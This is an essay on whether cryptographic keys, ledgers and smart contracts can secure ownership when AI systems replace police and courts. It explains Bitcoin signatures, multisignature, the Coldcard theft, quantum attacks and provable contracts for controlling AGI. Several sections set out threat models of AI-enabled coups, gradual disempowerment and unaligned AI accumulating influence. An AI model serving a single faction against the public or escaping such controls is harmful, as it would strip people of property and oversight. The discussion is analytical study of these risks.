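# Cryptographic ownership as a substitute for courts and police when AI does the enforcing

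## Why ownership has needed enforcers, and what automating them changes

Ownership is a claim that one person holds against other people. Someone who owns a field can keep others off it, sell it, rent it out or leave it to an heir, but all of this depends on how other people behave. Neighbours have to stay out, a buyer has to believe that the seller can hand the field over, and a court and police have to remove a trespasser who refuses to leave. Until now, these enforcers have been human beings, who can refuse an order. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their work, owners will depend on whoever directs the AI systems, or on the systems themselves. One proposed remedy is to uphold ownership with cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes and digital signatures, so that owners can keep what they have without relying on anyone's loyalty.

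### Title and control

Legal title to a thing and control of it usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, separates them as lawyers do. Possession is control of a resource, a relation between a person and a thing. Property is a relation between people, and exchanging it takes at least three parties: the buyer, the seller, and a state or other authority that backs the bargain. Hodgson quotes the legal philosopher Antony Honoré, who thought the step from "having" a thing to "having a right to" it was a major intellectual achievement, without which society would have been impossible. Ownership is a bundle of rights. Roman law already distinguished the rights to use a thing, take income from it and alter it, and lawyers add the rights to sell it and to pledge it for a loan. A tenant has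 the right to use the property but usually not the right to sell it.

The economist Yoram Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, defines a person's economic right over an asset as the ability, "in expected terms", to consume it or exchange it for something else. In this model, people want economic rights, and legal rights are a means of getting them. Someone therefore has weaker economic rights over a thing that thieves can easily take, even if they hold legal title to it. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, highlights an even blunter wording of Barzel's, which defines these rights by what people believe they can do rather than what the law entitles them to do.

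The words "in expected terms" imply a probability. *Economic Property Rights* (Barzel and Allen, 2023) treats the strength of a right as the chance that the owner's choice will take effect, which is less than certain because other people and nature can interfere (the book's example is deer in the vegetable garden). Suppose that every year there is a 2 per cent risk that somebody takes a woman's house and nobody puts the matter right. The chance that she still has it after thirty years is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent, even though her deed remains valid throughout.

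Having a legal right to something is different from being able to use or enjoy it. A thief can use a stolen car without any right to it, and a robber can spoil a walk through Central Park at eleven at night for someone who has every right to be there. Squatters are less secure than legal owners, which Barzel and Allen attribute to the weaker protection squatters expect from police and courts rather than to the missing deed itself. They conclude that legal rights usually strengthen economic rights but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Where no third party enforces a claim, the holder has to enforce it himself.

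Hodgson objects to calling control a "right" because the car thief would then have one too, which obscures what is distinctive about rights. He also argues that an economics of pure control leaves out some of the reasons people obey property law. They partly fear the penalty, but they also think the law is just or accept the authority that made it. Hodgson considers the reply that the dispute is only about words and that a careful reader can translate between the two vocabularies. He rejects it because the translation would still leave out these other motives.

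Both accounts are needed. Barzel's definition gives the right test, which is whether the owner can still use and sell the asset when someone stronger wants it. Hodgson's point explains why protection has needed so few resources. Most people leave their neighbour's field alone even when no policeman is guarding it, and the police do their jobs partly because they believe the law deserves their support.

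### Enforcement runs on obedience

Coercive enforcement means upholding a claim by force or the threat of it, through courts, police or armies. When an owner wants a trespasser out, she files a complaint, a judge makes an order, an official serves it, and if the trespasser still won't leave, police officers remove him. An army backs up the police, though it almost never has to act. The people involved at each step have some discretion.

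Confiscation depends on the same chain of people. A government that wants to take a hundred thousand homes needs clerks to find the titles, judges to approve the orders or at least not block them, and many officers to carry out the evictions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this dependence central to their account of the state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, markets and cultures have served human interests tolerably well because they could not run without human participation, and that these systems may stop serving those interests as AI replaces the participants. This could happen through many separate decisions to hand over one more task, each sensible to the people who make it, without any sudden seizure of power by machines.

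The security forces, on their account, tie a government to its people in two ways. First, a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, whole organisations or single officers can refuse particular orders. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff the security services. Revolution remains a last resort, and the possibility of unrest restrains even governments that never face it.

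This is a loose check. Human police and soldiers have carried out confiscations, deportations and genocides, and Kulveit and colleagues say that property can be seized and rights revoked in a system staffed entirely by people. They claim only that the human element left people some influence over the system, and that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That does little for an owner who lost her farm in the meantime, but a limit on how far and how long a government can plunder its own population is still valuable to everyone who has kept their property so far.

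Automation weakens two ties between a government and its people. Autonomous weapons and police systems have no families in the town they patrol, and a government that can run its forces without recruits doesn't have to worry about offending the people who would have supplied them. AI surveillance adds to the effect by helping a state predict unrest and break it up before it puts pressure on anyone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked through the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where a leader who would once have needed the cooperation of officers and soldiers relies on AI systems loyal to him alone.

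The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes the line and adds that it was true until recently, when programmers began to hand authority to AI agents, programs that pursue complex goals with little supervision. So when AI replaces the officers who might have refused an order, owners are in danger from enforcement systems that either obey one person too well or obey nobody.

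Enforcement also depends on courts. Kolt expects AI agents to produce and enforce law, and points out that AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write judicial opinions, though their reliability as judges is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about law becoming too complex for people to follow without a machine's help than about wrong verdicts. An owner could then hold a valid title but be unable to argue for it herself.

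Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons a government might hand over this much, including rivalry with other states, cheaper administration and, most relevant here, control, since an AI system that works as intended builds no power base of its own and does not challenge an order out of conviction. Governments also have a financial incentive. Those that depend on taxes from their citizens' work have reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content, but if AI systems come to produce most of the output, they will also produce most of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend on oil or other outside income and tend to become more independent of their citizens.

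The comparison supports only part of the argument. Rentier states show what can happen when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, but human beings still staff their armies, and their rulers spend part of the oil money on keeping those armies loyal. They can't show what would happen in a state whose soldiers cannot be disloyal, because no such state has existed. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, also shows that the pattern is not inevitable. The case for gradual disempowerment relies on a mechanism and historical analogy, and it doesn't measure how much owners are now protected by the possibility that enforcers will refuse orders. The mechanism is still hard to fault, because someone who can have orders carried out without anyone's consent can do more than someone who needs that consent.

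A more direct answer would be to build enforcers that refuse unlawful orders. Kolt describes a field called legal alignment, which aims to design AI systems that follow legal rules and principles. Such a police system might protect owners better than a tired or corrupt officer does, and if people could rely on it, they would have little need for an alternative. Kolt sees serious obstacles, because lawmakers wrote existing law for humans and AI agents will help shape the rules that bind them. It also matters who can change the system's instructions afterwards. Whether AI systems would honour human claims for reasons of their own is a separate question.

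### What a starting share is worth

Secure ownership also matters for an argument about how people might fare in competition with AI. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their users want), described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that if an AI system with its own aims finds a good way to gain flexible influence, people with aligned AI of similar ability can copy the method, and so they need not fall behind. Flexible influence means resources whose use can be decided later, such as money, land, political power or the computing capacity that AI systems run on.

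Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide themselves into 99 groups with 1 per cent each, and each group could copy the unaligned AI's strategy. By symmetry, all hundred players should expect to end up with the same amount, so the people should expect to have 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future. They might do better by cooperating. People can gather flexible influence first and work out later what they want to use it for.

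The assumption has well-known weak points. The symmetry argument fully holds only in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the real world, a side can also threaten to destroy things that everyone needs. Goals that are easy to check may be easier to hand over to an AI system than the things most people care about. People also have to use some of their resources to stay alive and sane while they compete, which a machine doesn't need to do.

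The arithmetic above also depends on a condition that gets less attention, which is that each of the 99 groups keeps its hundredth of the resources while it plays. If one group commands the automated police, its best strategy may be to take the other groups' land and data centres, and the others cannot copy this strategy because they have no police. One could reply that armed force is itself a resource and should be counted from the start. That would save the assumption, but houses, pensions and savings make up a large share of the world's wealth and close to none of its armed force, so a household that looked well placed on paper would begin the game with almost nothing.

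### Ownership without enforcers

The cryptographic proposal is meant to meet that condition without loyal police. Its central claim is that the right technical arrangement makes seizure impossible, whereas a law only forbids it. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in 2021 that encryption helps individuals resist coercion, while drones let states coerce without conscripts. On this view, drones remove the soldiers who might refuse orders, but encryption arrives at the same time and makes owners less dependent on such refusals.

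Cryptographic ownership relies mainly on three devices. A private key is a secret number that lets its holder authorise transfers of an asset. A ledger is a record of who controls which asset, copied across many computers; the main kind is a blockchain. A smart contract is a program on a ledger that holds assets and moves them when the conditions in its code are met. Together they are supposed to provide self-enforcing ownership, which is control of an asset that technical rules uphold without anyone ordering anyone else to use force. The owner in this proposal relies on a calculation that an attacker cannot complete, whereas the owners Barzel and Allen describe, who must enforce their claims themselves, rely on their own efforts or on the goodwill of the people they deal with.

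In Hodgson's terms, the proposal offers possession but not property. Whoever has the key controls the money, so a thief who copies the key has the same standing under the ledger's rules as the person who earned the money. Giving up legal title is a real loss for anyone who can count on a decent court, but a smaller one for someone whose court answers to a hostile government, since the title was not going to protect her anyway.

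Two questions test any system of ownership, old or new: who must cooperate for a claim to hold, and what can a party with overwhelming force still do? A claim to a house depends on a land registry, a judge, some police officers and a mostly law-abiding neighbourhood, and a party with overwhelming force can take the house. A claim to a bank deposit also depends on the bank's staff, and an order to freeze the account is enough to put the money out of the owner's reach without physical force. The strongest version of the case for cryptographic ownership is that an asset on a ledger needs no particular person's cooperation except the owner's, and that no amount of force can move it without the key.

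## How a private key and a shared ledger decide who controls a digital asset

Bitcoin is the simplest test of that claim because it has no company or administrator who could hand over a coin on request. Suppose Ana has one bitcoin and wants to pay it to Ben.

### From key to block

Ana's wallet, the program or device that stores her keys, generates her private key by picking a random number d from about 2^256 possibilities. It then calculates a public key Q, which she can show to anybody. The calculation uses a curve called secp256k1, whose points satisfy y² = x³ + 7 (all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed 256-bit prime number). A rule for "adding" two points on the curve gives a third, and Q is the sum of d copies of a fixed starting point G, written Q = dG. A computer can calculate Q from d in well under a second by repeated doubling. Calculating d from Q is far harder,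 and Ana's control of her bitcoin depends on that difference.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes Bitcoin as a record of transactions, in which a bitcoin exists as the unspent output of an earlier payment. The ledger keeps no account balances. Each output has a locking script, a short condition that the next transaction must meet. Usually the condition is a signature that matches a particular public key. To pay Ben, Ana's wallet writes a message that names the output she is spending and creates a new one locked to Ben's key, then signs the message.

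Bitcoin has two signature methods. The newer one, the Schnorr signature, was added in 2021 and is easier to follow. The wallet picks a second random number k, which it never uses again, and computes the point R = kG. It then computes e by putting R, Q and the message through a hash function, which turns any input into a short number. It computes s = k + ed and publishes R and s as the signature. Anyone can check whether sG equals R + eQ. They are equal if the wallet used the right d, because sG = kG + edG. The check doesn't reveal d, because k hides it. If a thief alters the message to send the coin to himself, e changes and the equation fails.

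A valid signature therefore proves only that someone who knew d approved this exact transfer. That person might not have been Ana, or Ana might have obtained the coin dishonestly or signed under threat.

Ana's wallet sends the signed transaction to the network, where it waits in a queue called the mempool. Each node, a computer that checks the ledger for itself, verifies that the output exists and is unspent, and that the signature fits. A miner gathers waiting transactions into a block and searches for a number that gives the block a hash below a set threshold. Miners can find this number only by trial and error, and one succeeds about every ten minutes on average. The successful miner collects a reward and sends the block to the nodes, which check everything in it again. Other miners then build their next block on top. Two branches can compete briefly, but miners lose the work they put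 into an abandoned branch, so they settle on the longest valid one. According to Babbush and colleagues, the work needed to reverse a payment grows exponentially with the number of blocks above it, and in practice Ben can treat the coin as his after a few blocks.

### Refusal instead of force

Mallory could try to work out Ana's private key, d, from her public key. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the limit for any ordinary method that only adds points and compares the results. Such a method reveals something about d only when it produces the same point in two different ways. After W additions it has about W²/2 pairs of points to compare, and each pair can match for at most one value of d. There are about 2^256 possible keys, so Mallory needs roughly 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) additions to cover half of them. At a billion billion additions a second,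 that would take about ten trillion years.

This limit doesn't rule out a faster method that exploits some special feature of the curve, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. People trust the curve because mathematicians have looked for a shortcut for decades without finding one.

If Mallory sends out a payment with a bogus signature, every node runs the check, finds a mismatch and drops the payment. A miner who put it in a block would waste the electricity, because the other nodes would discard the block. Mallory can edit the copy on his own computer to give himself every bitcoin in existence, but Ben's computer will go on using its own copy. Nobody has to find Mallory, serve him with an order or overpower him. People who run nodes have a selfish reason to check, since an operator who skips the test may end up accepting worthless payments. (Miners acting together can delay or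 shut out a valid payment, but they can't sign one for Ana.)

This arrangement hurts victims of theft. A bank can often reverse a forged payment, but Babbush and colleagues note that blockchains tend to offer no recourse after a fraudulent one.

### Dividing control among several keys

If a single key controls Ana's bitcoin, she could lose all of it to one house fire or one burglar. Bitcoin's scripts can instead require signatures from any t of n listed keys, an arrangement called multisignature. Ana could use a 2-of-3 script and keep one key at home, one in a bank's deposit box and one at her sister's house.

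| What happens | Keys Ana can use | Keys the thief can use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys one key | 2 | 0 | Ana can spend |
| A burglar carries one off | 2 | 1 | Ana can spend, the burglar can't |
| Fire destroys one, a burglar carries off another | 1 | 1 | Nobody can spend |
| Fire destroys two | 1 | 0 | Nobody can spend |
| A hacker copies two | 3 | 2 | Either can spend, and the first confirmed payment wins |

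A t-of-n script survives the loss of n − t keys and the theft of t − 1. If each key independently has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed over ten years, Ana's risk of losing the coin this way falls from 5 per cent with one key to about 0.7 per cent with 2-of-3. The same arithmetic applies to theft. Requiring all three signatures would make theft much harder but raise the risk of loss to about 14 per cent. If a key is lost or stolen, Ana should move the coin to three new keys, because the old set can no longer withstand as many further losses or thefts.

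Threshold signing gets a similar result without listing several keys on the ledger. If Ana's private key is 7, her software can hide it on the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. She then gives three devices one value each: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. One value is compatible with every possible key, but any two fix the line, and 2 × 12 − 17 gives back 7. (Real systems do this with enormous numbers and remainders.) The devices can also sign without reassembling the key. The private key d appears in the Schnorr formula s = k + ed only in a simple multiplication, so if the devices share k along its own line, each can compute a partial signature from its shares, and anyone can combine two of these into a full one. The ledger then contains one ordinary signature. The owner can also replace the shares without moving the coin, which isn't possible with a multisignature script. The drawback is that threshold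 signing needs more complicated software, and owners have lost money through complicated software, as the Coldcard thefts described below show.

Inheritance is awkward under any of these schemes. A court can declare Ana's daughter her heir and a land registry will act on the ruling, but Bitcoin has no registrar to carry it out. Most wallets derive all their keys from one seed, a master secret that the owner can write down as a list of words. If Ana gives her daughter the list, her daughter can spend the coin immediately. If her daughter and a solicitor each hold one key of a 2-of-3 set, they can spend it together before or after Ana's death. Ana could instead write a script in which her own key always works and her daughter's starts working only when the coin has not moved for a year. She would then have to move it every year, and a long illness could stop her from doing so, which would give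 her daughter access while Ana was still alive. Any backup method for owners who forget their seed raises the same difficulty, because a thief could use it too.

### Lost keys and weak keys

Lost coins are hard to count because a coin whose key is gone looks the same as one whose owner has chosen not to move it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin, more than a tenth of all that will ever exist, are dormant and have locks that a quantum computer could open. Their estimate includes abandoned coins and may include some whose owners still have the keys.

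Even an owner who guards her key carefully can lose her coin if her wallet generated a weak key. On 29 July 2026 thieves began to empty wallets created on Coldcards, small devices that the Canadian company Coinkite sells for keeping bitcoin keys off the internet. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that 1,196 addresses were emptied in 41 minutes, with the loss of 1,082.65 bitcoin then worth about $70.2 million. By 3 August Fortune (2026) put the losses at $116 million. Galaxy, the firm that traced the transfers, warned that the pattern it found identifies whoever made them but doesn't necessarily prove that each one was a theft, according to TechSpot.

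Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026), a technical bulletin for Bitcoin developers, explains the fault. A 2021 code change unintentionally made the device generate seeds with a software routine that started from predictable values, instead of using the chip's hardware source of randomness. On one model, the Mk3, seeds had about 40 bits of unpredictability instead of 128. That leaves around a trillion possible seeds, while a sound seed has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities. An attacker could try all of the trillion and look for the matching addresses on the public ledger. Newer models mixed in some extra randomness but still fell well short of the intended level. Installing corrected firmware doesn't repair an old seed, so owners had to create new ones and move their coins.

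Owners who added at least 50 private dice rolls when they made the seed were safe from this bug. Each fair roll supplies about 2.6 bits of randomness, so 50 rolls are enough by themselves for a full-strength seed. Multisignature helped some owners, but TechSpot points out that it gave no protection to those whose required keys all came from affected devices. The 0.7 per cent figure in Ana's example assumed that her keys fail independently, so it doesn't apply to three keys from one manufacturer that share a bug.

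The thieves had the right keys, so they could produce valid signatures without breaking Bitcoin's cryptography. The nodes accepted the payments, as their software required.

### Quantum computers and exposed keys

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, to compute a private key from its public key in a manageable number of steps. The algorithm needs logical qubits, which are error-corrected units each built from many unreliable physical qubits. Its running time depends mostly on how many Toffoli gates, a basic quantum operation, it has to perform.

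Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimate that breaking secp256k1 would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimate that a superconducting machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits to do this, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. Because the first half of the computation is the same for every key, the machine could complete it in advance and then find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

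Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits so that nobody could use them, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them. Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers unsurprising given similar published work, writing in the thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) on a discussion list run by the US standards body NIST. Openly described designs have since gone further. Guang and colleagues start from a design that needs 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million gates, and show how to replace its long computation with 102 shorter ones that each need 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates. The total work goes up, but each run has to stay free of errors for a much shorter time, so the hardware can be less reliable. At the speed Babbush and colleagues assume, one machine would take about five hours to complete all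 102 runs.

No such machine exists. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest current devices have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that demonstrations of logical qubits have reached about a hundred or fewer. A capable machine would need roughly 400 times as many physical qubits as current devices have, but that gap has been shrinking as devices grow and estimates of the number required fall. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of a capable machine might be thefts on a blockchain instead of an announcement.

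A coin is at risk from quantum computers when its public key is visible. In Bitcoin's first years, the usual script, pay-to-public-key (P2PK), put the public key on the ledger. Later scripts store only a hash of the key, which quantum computers can't feasibly reverse, and reveal the key when the owner spends. Taproot, introduced in 2021, went back to showing a public key. People also expose their keys by reusing an address after spending from it. Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoin with exposed keys, including 1.7 million in P2PK scripts. An attacker could spend days working on each exposed key.

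Hiding a public key gives less protection when its owner spends. Once Ana's payment reaches the mempool, her public key is visible, and an attacker who needs nine minutes to derive her private key can try to get a rival payment into a block first. The wait for the next block varies randomly and averages about ten minutes, so the chance that it lasts longer than nine is e^(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. The paper gives this as the success rate for an idealised attack. On Litecoin, which aims for a block every two and a half minutes, the rate is under 3 per cent.

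### Should the network freeze exposed coins?

Signature schemes that resist quantum computers already exist, and attentive owners could move to one once Bitcoin supports it. The dispute is about owners who don't move. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal known as BIP-361, would have the network stop accepting payments to vulnerable addresses about three years after activation. Two years later, nodes would no longer accept an old signature by itself.

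When the plan drew wide attention in April, it would have permanently frozen any coins left behind. Exame's *Desenvolvedores propõem congelar bitcoins de Satoshi por risco de ataques quânticos* (2026) noted that these would include some 1.1 million that belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Under the June text, an owner could recover frozen coins by proving that she knows the master secret from which her wallet derives its keys. Most wallets built since 2012 have such a secret, and the derivation often includes a one-way step, so a quantum attacker who has worked out one key still doesn't know the secret. No one has found a comparable test for P2PK coins, and for those Lopp and colleagues support a rule that would slow down spending.

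Opponents object to the precedent a freeze would set. Exame quotes the social-media account TFTC, which argued that Bitcoin could recover from a quantum theft but not from a freeze agreed by its developers, because governments would then ask for the same treatment of coins under sanctions. Critics also mentioned owners who are in prison or haven't heard of the change. If the two camps can't agree, the network might fork, with participants split between different sets of rules. Lopp said he disliked his own plan and had written it because he disliked the alternative more. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments regulate the recovery of abandoned coins like salvage from a shipwreck, but recommend that the Bitcoin community destroy the coins first.

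An owner of an exposed P2PK coin who never hears about any of this would lose the use of it through either a freeze or a quantum theft. If a quantum computer capable of the theft arrives late or never, she is worse off under a freeze. For everyone else, the dispute shows a limit to the claim that an owner needs nobody's cooperation. The people who choose which software to run can stop Ana's key from working without ever learning it, although a freeze wouldn't give her coin to anyone.

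### AI against the mathematics and against the software

Elliptic-curve cryptography might also fail sooner if an AI system found a shortcut that mathematicians have missed. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the finding reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps for the smallest version, and from an estimated 2^150 to 2^108 gates for a larger one, which is still too many to be practical. The model took about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance.

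A more alarming rumour spread in late November that an AI company had broken modern encryption. Anthropic had published four theoretical papers. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, which underlie two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats known methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the result was theoretically surprising and that the machine it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, a group of cryptographers formed to review the work expects the attack to improve soon. The group advises people to keep moving to quantum-resistant schemes and to combine several that rely on different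 mathematics.

Neither result affects the curve that protects Ana's coin. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw a draft, said he did not believe the November work affected Bitcoin or Ethereum, the largest smart-contract ledger, as they run today. The work does slightly weaken ML-DSA, a signature scheme that a blockchain could adopt as a replacement. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher and a co-author of Babbush's paper, took the news as support for signatures based only on hashes. The reviewers also want systems designed to let people replace a scheme quickly, which is hard for Bitcoin, where upgrades have often taken years.

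The record on software is worse. Bitcoin Optech reports that several developers immediately reproduced the Coldcard attack using advanced AI models. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, adds that Coinkite had checked its firmware with AI tools, which missed the flaw in how components interacted. It is unknown whether the thieves used AI. On the evidence of 2026, an owner has much more to fear from AI that finds a mistake in her wallet than from AI that breaks the elliptic-curve mathematics protecting her key, though a secret mathematical attack would leave little trace until someone used it.

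### What the coin will buy

A key lets Ana control one bitcoin but not its price. Babbush and colleagues attribute the value of such assets partly to their security and partly to public confidence, and compare them with ordinary money, which also depends on people trusting a shared system. That confidence can survive thefts from individual owners. Fortune found that bitcoin's price slipped by less than 1 per cent in the days after the Coldcard thefts. But confidence can also fall when every key is still secret. Lopp and colleagues expect that just knowing a capable quantum computer exists will damage people's faith in Bitcoin, whether or not anyone attacks it.

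Ana can't use a bitcoin as food or shelter, so on Barzel's test her ownership depends entirely on exchange, which requires a willing seller. If the people or AI systems that control food, housing and computing power stopped accepting bitcoin, the ledger would still list her coin and her signature would still move it, but she could buy nothing with it.

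## How smart contracts carry out agreements without a court

Even if Ana finds a willing seller, either she has to pay first and risk receiving nothing, or the seller has to ship first and risk not being paid. People usually accept this risk because they can go to court. A smart contract is meant to replace the court by holding Ana's money until the seller has done what they agreed.

### Szabo's vending machine

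Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, introduced the term "smart contract" in 1994. According to Right Click Save's *Are Smart Contracts Real Contracts*, he defined it in a 1996 article as a set of digital promises together with the procedures by which the parties carry them out, and called the vending machine its "primitive ancestor". A customer puts in a coin and gets a drink and some change, and the customer and seller don't have to know or trust each other. The metal box matters as much as the mechanism, because breaking it open has to cost a thief more than the coins inside are worth.

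Szabo (1997) argued in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* that cryptography could protect many agreements from cheating by the parties and interference by outsiders, if someone could write the terms as an algorithm. One of his examples is a car bought on credit. The lender has electronic access to the car, which ends permanently when the buyer makes the last payment.

Szabo had no shared ledger on which to run such programs. Ethereum provided one in 2015. Each contract on Ethereum has a fixed address, and to use one, Ana sends a transaction that specifies the contract, the function to run, the inputs and any money she is attaching. Once she makes a deposit, the ledger lists the contract's address as the holder. Unlike an ordinary address, a contract's address has no private key, so the money can leave only when the program sends it. Every node runs the same program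 from the same starting point and gets the same result, so an altered copy of the program is as useless as Mallory's edited ledger.

### A loan without a debt collector

Suppose Ana has tokens worth $150 that she doesn't want to sell, and she needs $100. She puts the tokens into a lending contract as collateral, and the contract releases $100 that Ben deposited there earlier. If Ana repays the debt, she gets all her tokens back. If their value falls to 120 per cent of the debt, anyone may pay off the debt and take tokens worth 5 per cent more than the payment. The contract gets the price from an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to it. (The example leaves out interest.)

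Now the tokens lose a fifth of their value and are worth $120. The contract can't act until somebody sends it a transaction, but the 5 per cent gives strangers a reason to watch it. One of them pays $100, which goes to Ben, and takes tokens worth $105. Ana gets back the remaining $15 in tokens and keeps the $100 she borrowed, so the sale costs her $5. Ben is repaid without learning her name. Ana could have prevented the sale by repaying $20 when the tokens were worth $126, because the threshold for a debt of $80 is only $96.

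The gap between $120 and $100 gives the stranger time to act. If the price drops so fast that the tokens are worth $90 before anyone sends a transaction, nobody will pay $100 for them. Ben then loses at least $10, while Ana can keep the money she borrowed. A court could order her to make up the difference from her wages, but the contract controls only the tokens.

### Only what the contract already holds

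A smart contract can enforce a promise only with assets it already holds. If Ben lends Ana $100 without collateral, the program can record that she hasn't repaid but can't make her pay.

Agreements to do work are even harder for a smart contract to enforce. Suppose Ben agrees to repair Ana's roof for $1,000. Ana locks the fee in a contract, and Ben adds a $200 deposit that he will lose if he doesn't do the job. The contract can send the $1,200 to one of them or divide it, but it can't repair the roof or detect whether Ben has. They could name a third person to settle disputes and require two of the three to sign before any money moves. That person would act as a judge but couldn't take the money alone. A promise about future conduct, such as not opening a rival shop for five years, needs a deposit that stays locked for five years, and a rich competitor might open the shop anyway and accept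 losing the deposit.

Full collateral also ties up a lot of capital. In a country with working courts, one house and one salary can back a mortgage, a phone contract and a builder's bill, because creditors don't expect all these debts to go bad at once. A contract that guarantees payment from its own holdings can't count the same coin towards two debts. To borrow $100 from each of ten lenders on the terms above, Ana would have to lock up $1,500. If she could have earned 5 per cent on that money elsewhere, she loses $75 a year. Self-enforcing credit therefore mostly serves people who already own something they can lock up. A couple whose main asset is thirty years of future wages can't borrow this way.

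### Terms that follow the asset

An ordinary contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a property right also binds strangers. If the right to use a path across a field is a property right, the field's next owner has to respect it. Legal systems allow only a short list of such rights, partly so that buyers don't have to search for unusual burdens. Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues argue in *Property Without Law* (2026) that smart contracts let people create their own property rights.

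An artist may want a share of the price each time someone resells her picture. European law gives her one, which falls from 4 per cent of the first €50,000 to 0.25 per cent of any amount above €500,000, with a cap of €12,500. American law does not, so an American artist can only put a clause requiring the share in her first sale, and if the buyer leaves it out when he resells, she can sue only him. If the picture is digital, she can put the clause in the token's code, along with a second clause that copies both into every later sale. Each buyer is then bound to pay the rate she chose, without a court order.

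In Hodgson's terms this goes a step beyond possession, since the clause burdens people who never dealt with the artist. OpenSea, once the largest marketplace for such tokens, offered royalties of this kind from 2021. Within months, buyers found that they could easily avoid them by putting a token inside a new one and selling the new one elsewhere. The original never changed hands, so no royalty fell due, and the code had no control over such deals. OpenSea stopped collecting royalties in February 2024, which Bechtold and colleagues attribute partly to this avoidance and also to a shrinking market and action by the US securities regulator. A newer standard lets the code restrict which marketplaces can handle a token, but they think it is too early to judge it.

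Bechtold and colleagues concede other weaknesses. A fork can leave two ledgers that list different owners, as happened on Ethereum after the 2016 theft from an investment fund called the DAO. Anyone can read the terms attached to a token, but understanding them is no easier than before. Code also makes it easy to divide an asset among many holders. Each holder can then block a sale that would reunite the asset, and a court can't use its usual remedy of paying off the holdouts.

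Automatic enforcement doesn't keep people out of court either, but it changes who has to sue. Under an ordinary contract, the person who didn't get what she was promised brings the case, while under a smart contract the person whose assets the code has already taken is more likely to bring it. Courts can also act against people even when they can't control the code. A decentralised autonomous organisation is a pool of assets that token holders run through a smart contract. It can keep its members' personal creditors from taking the pooled assets, but American courts have tended to treat the members as partners who are personally liable for the organisation's debts.

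Bechtold and colleagues conclude that people will still need the state to close loopholes and prevent abuse. If they are right, an owner who turned to code because she couldn't count on the state will still depend on it for that protection.

### Contracts that require a proof

An ordinary smart contract needs an instruction for every situation, which seriously limits its use if AI agents trade in ways that no programmer foresaw. In 2023, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a more flexible kind. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro calls it a provable contract and presents it as a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about as well as people can. He expects AGI by 2030 and doubts that lawsuits will restrain AGI systems that can hide where they came from.

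A provable contract sets limits and lets an agent choose any action within them. The agent submits an action together with a mathematical proof that the action stays within the limits. A small program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid, so people could use the agent's work without trusting the agent. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Omohundro points to a checker for the formal language Metamath that is only 708 lines long.

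For example, an AI system might manage a savings pool that owes its depositors 1,000 coins. The contract requires the pool's assets to be worth at least what it owes after every trade. The AI system can invent any strategy, but a trade that would leave the pool with assets worth 990 coins won't go through, because there is no valid proof that it meets this requirement.

The plan assumes that AI systems will be good at proving theorems, that people can state the rules exactly, and that nobody can tamper with or bypass the checker. The first assumption is the least doubtful. Omohundro cites a model that already solved 92.2 per cent of a standard set of problems.

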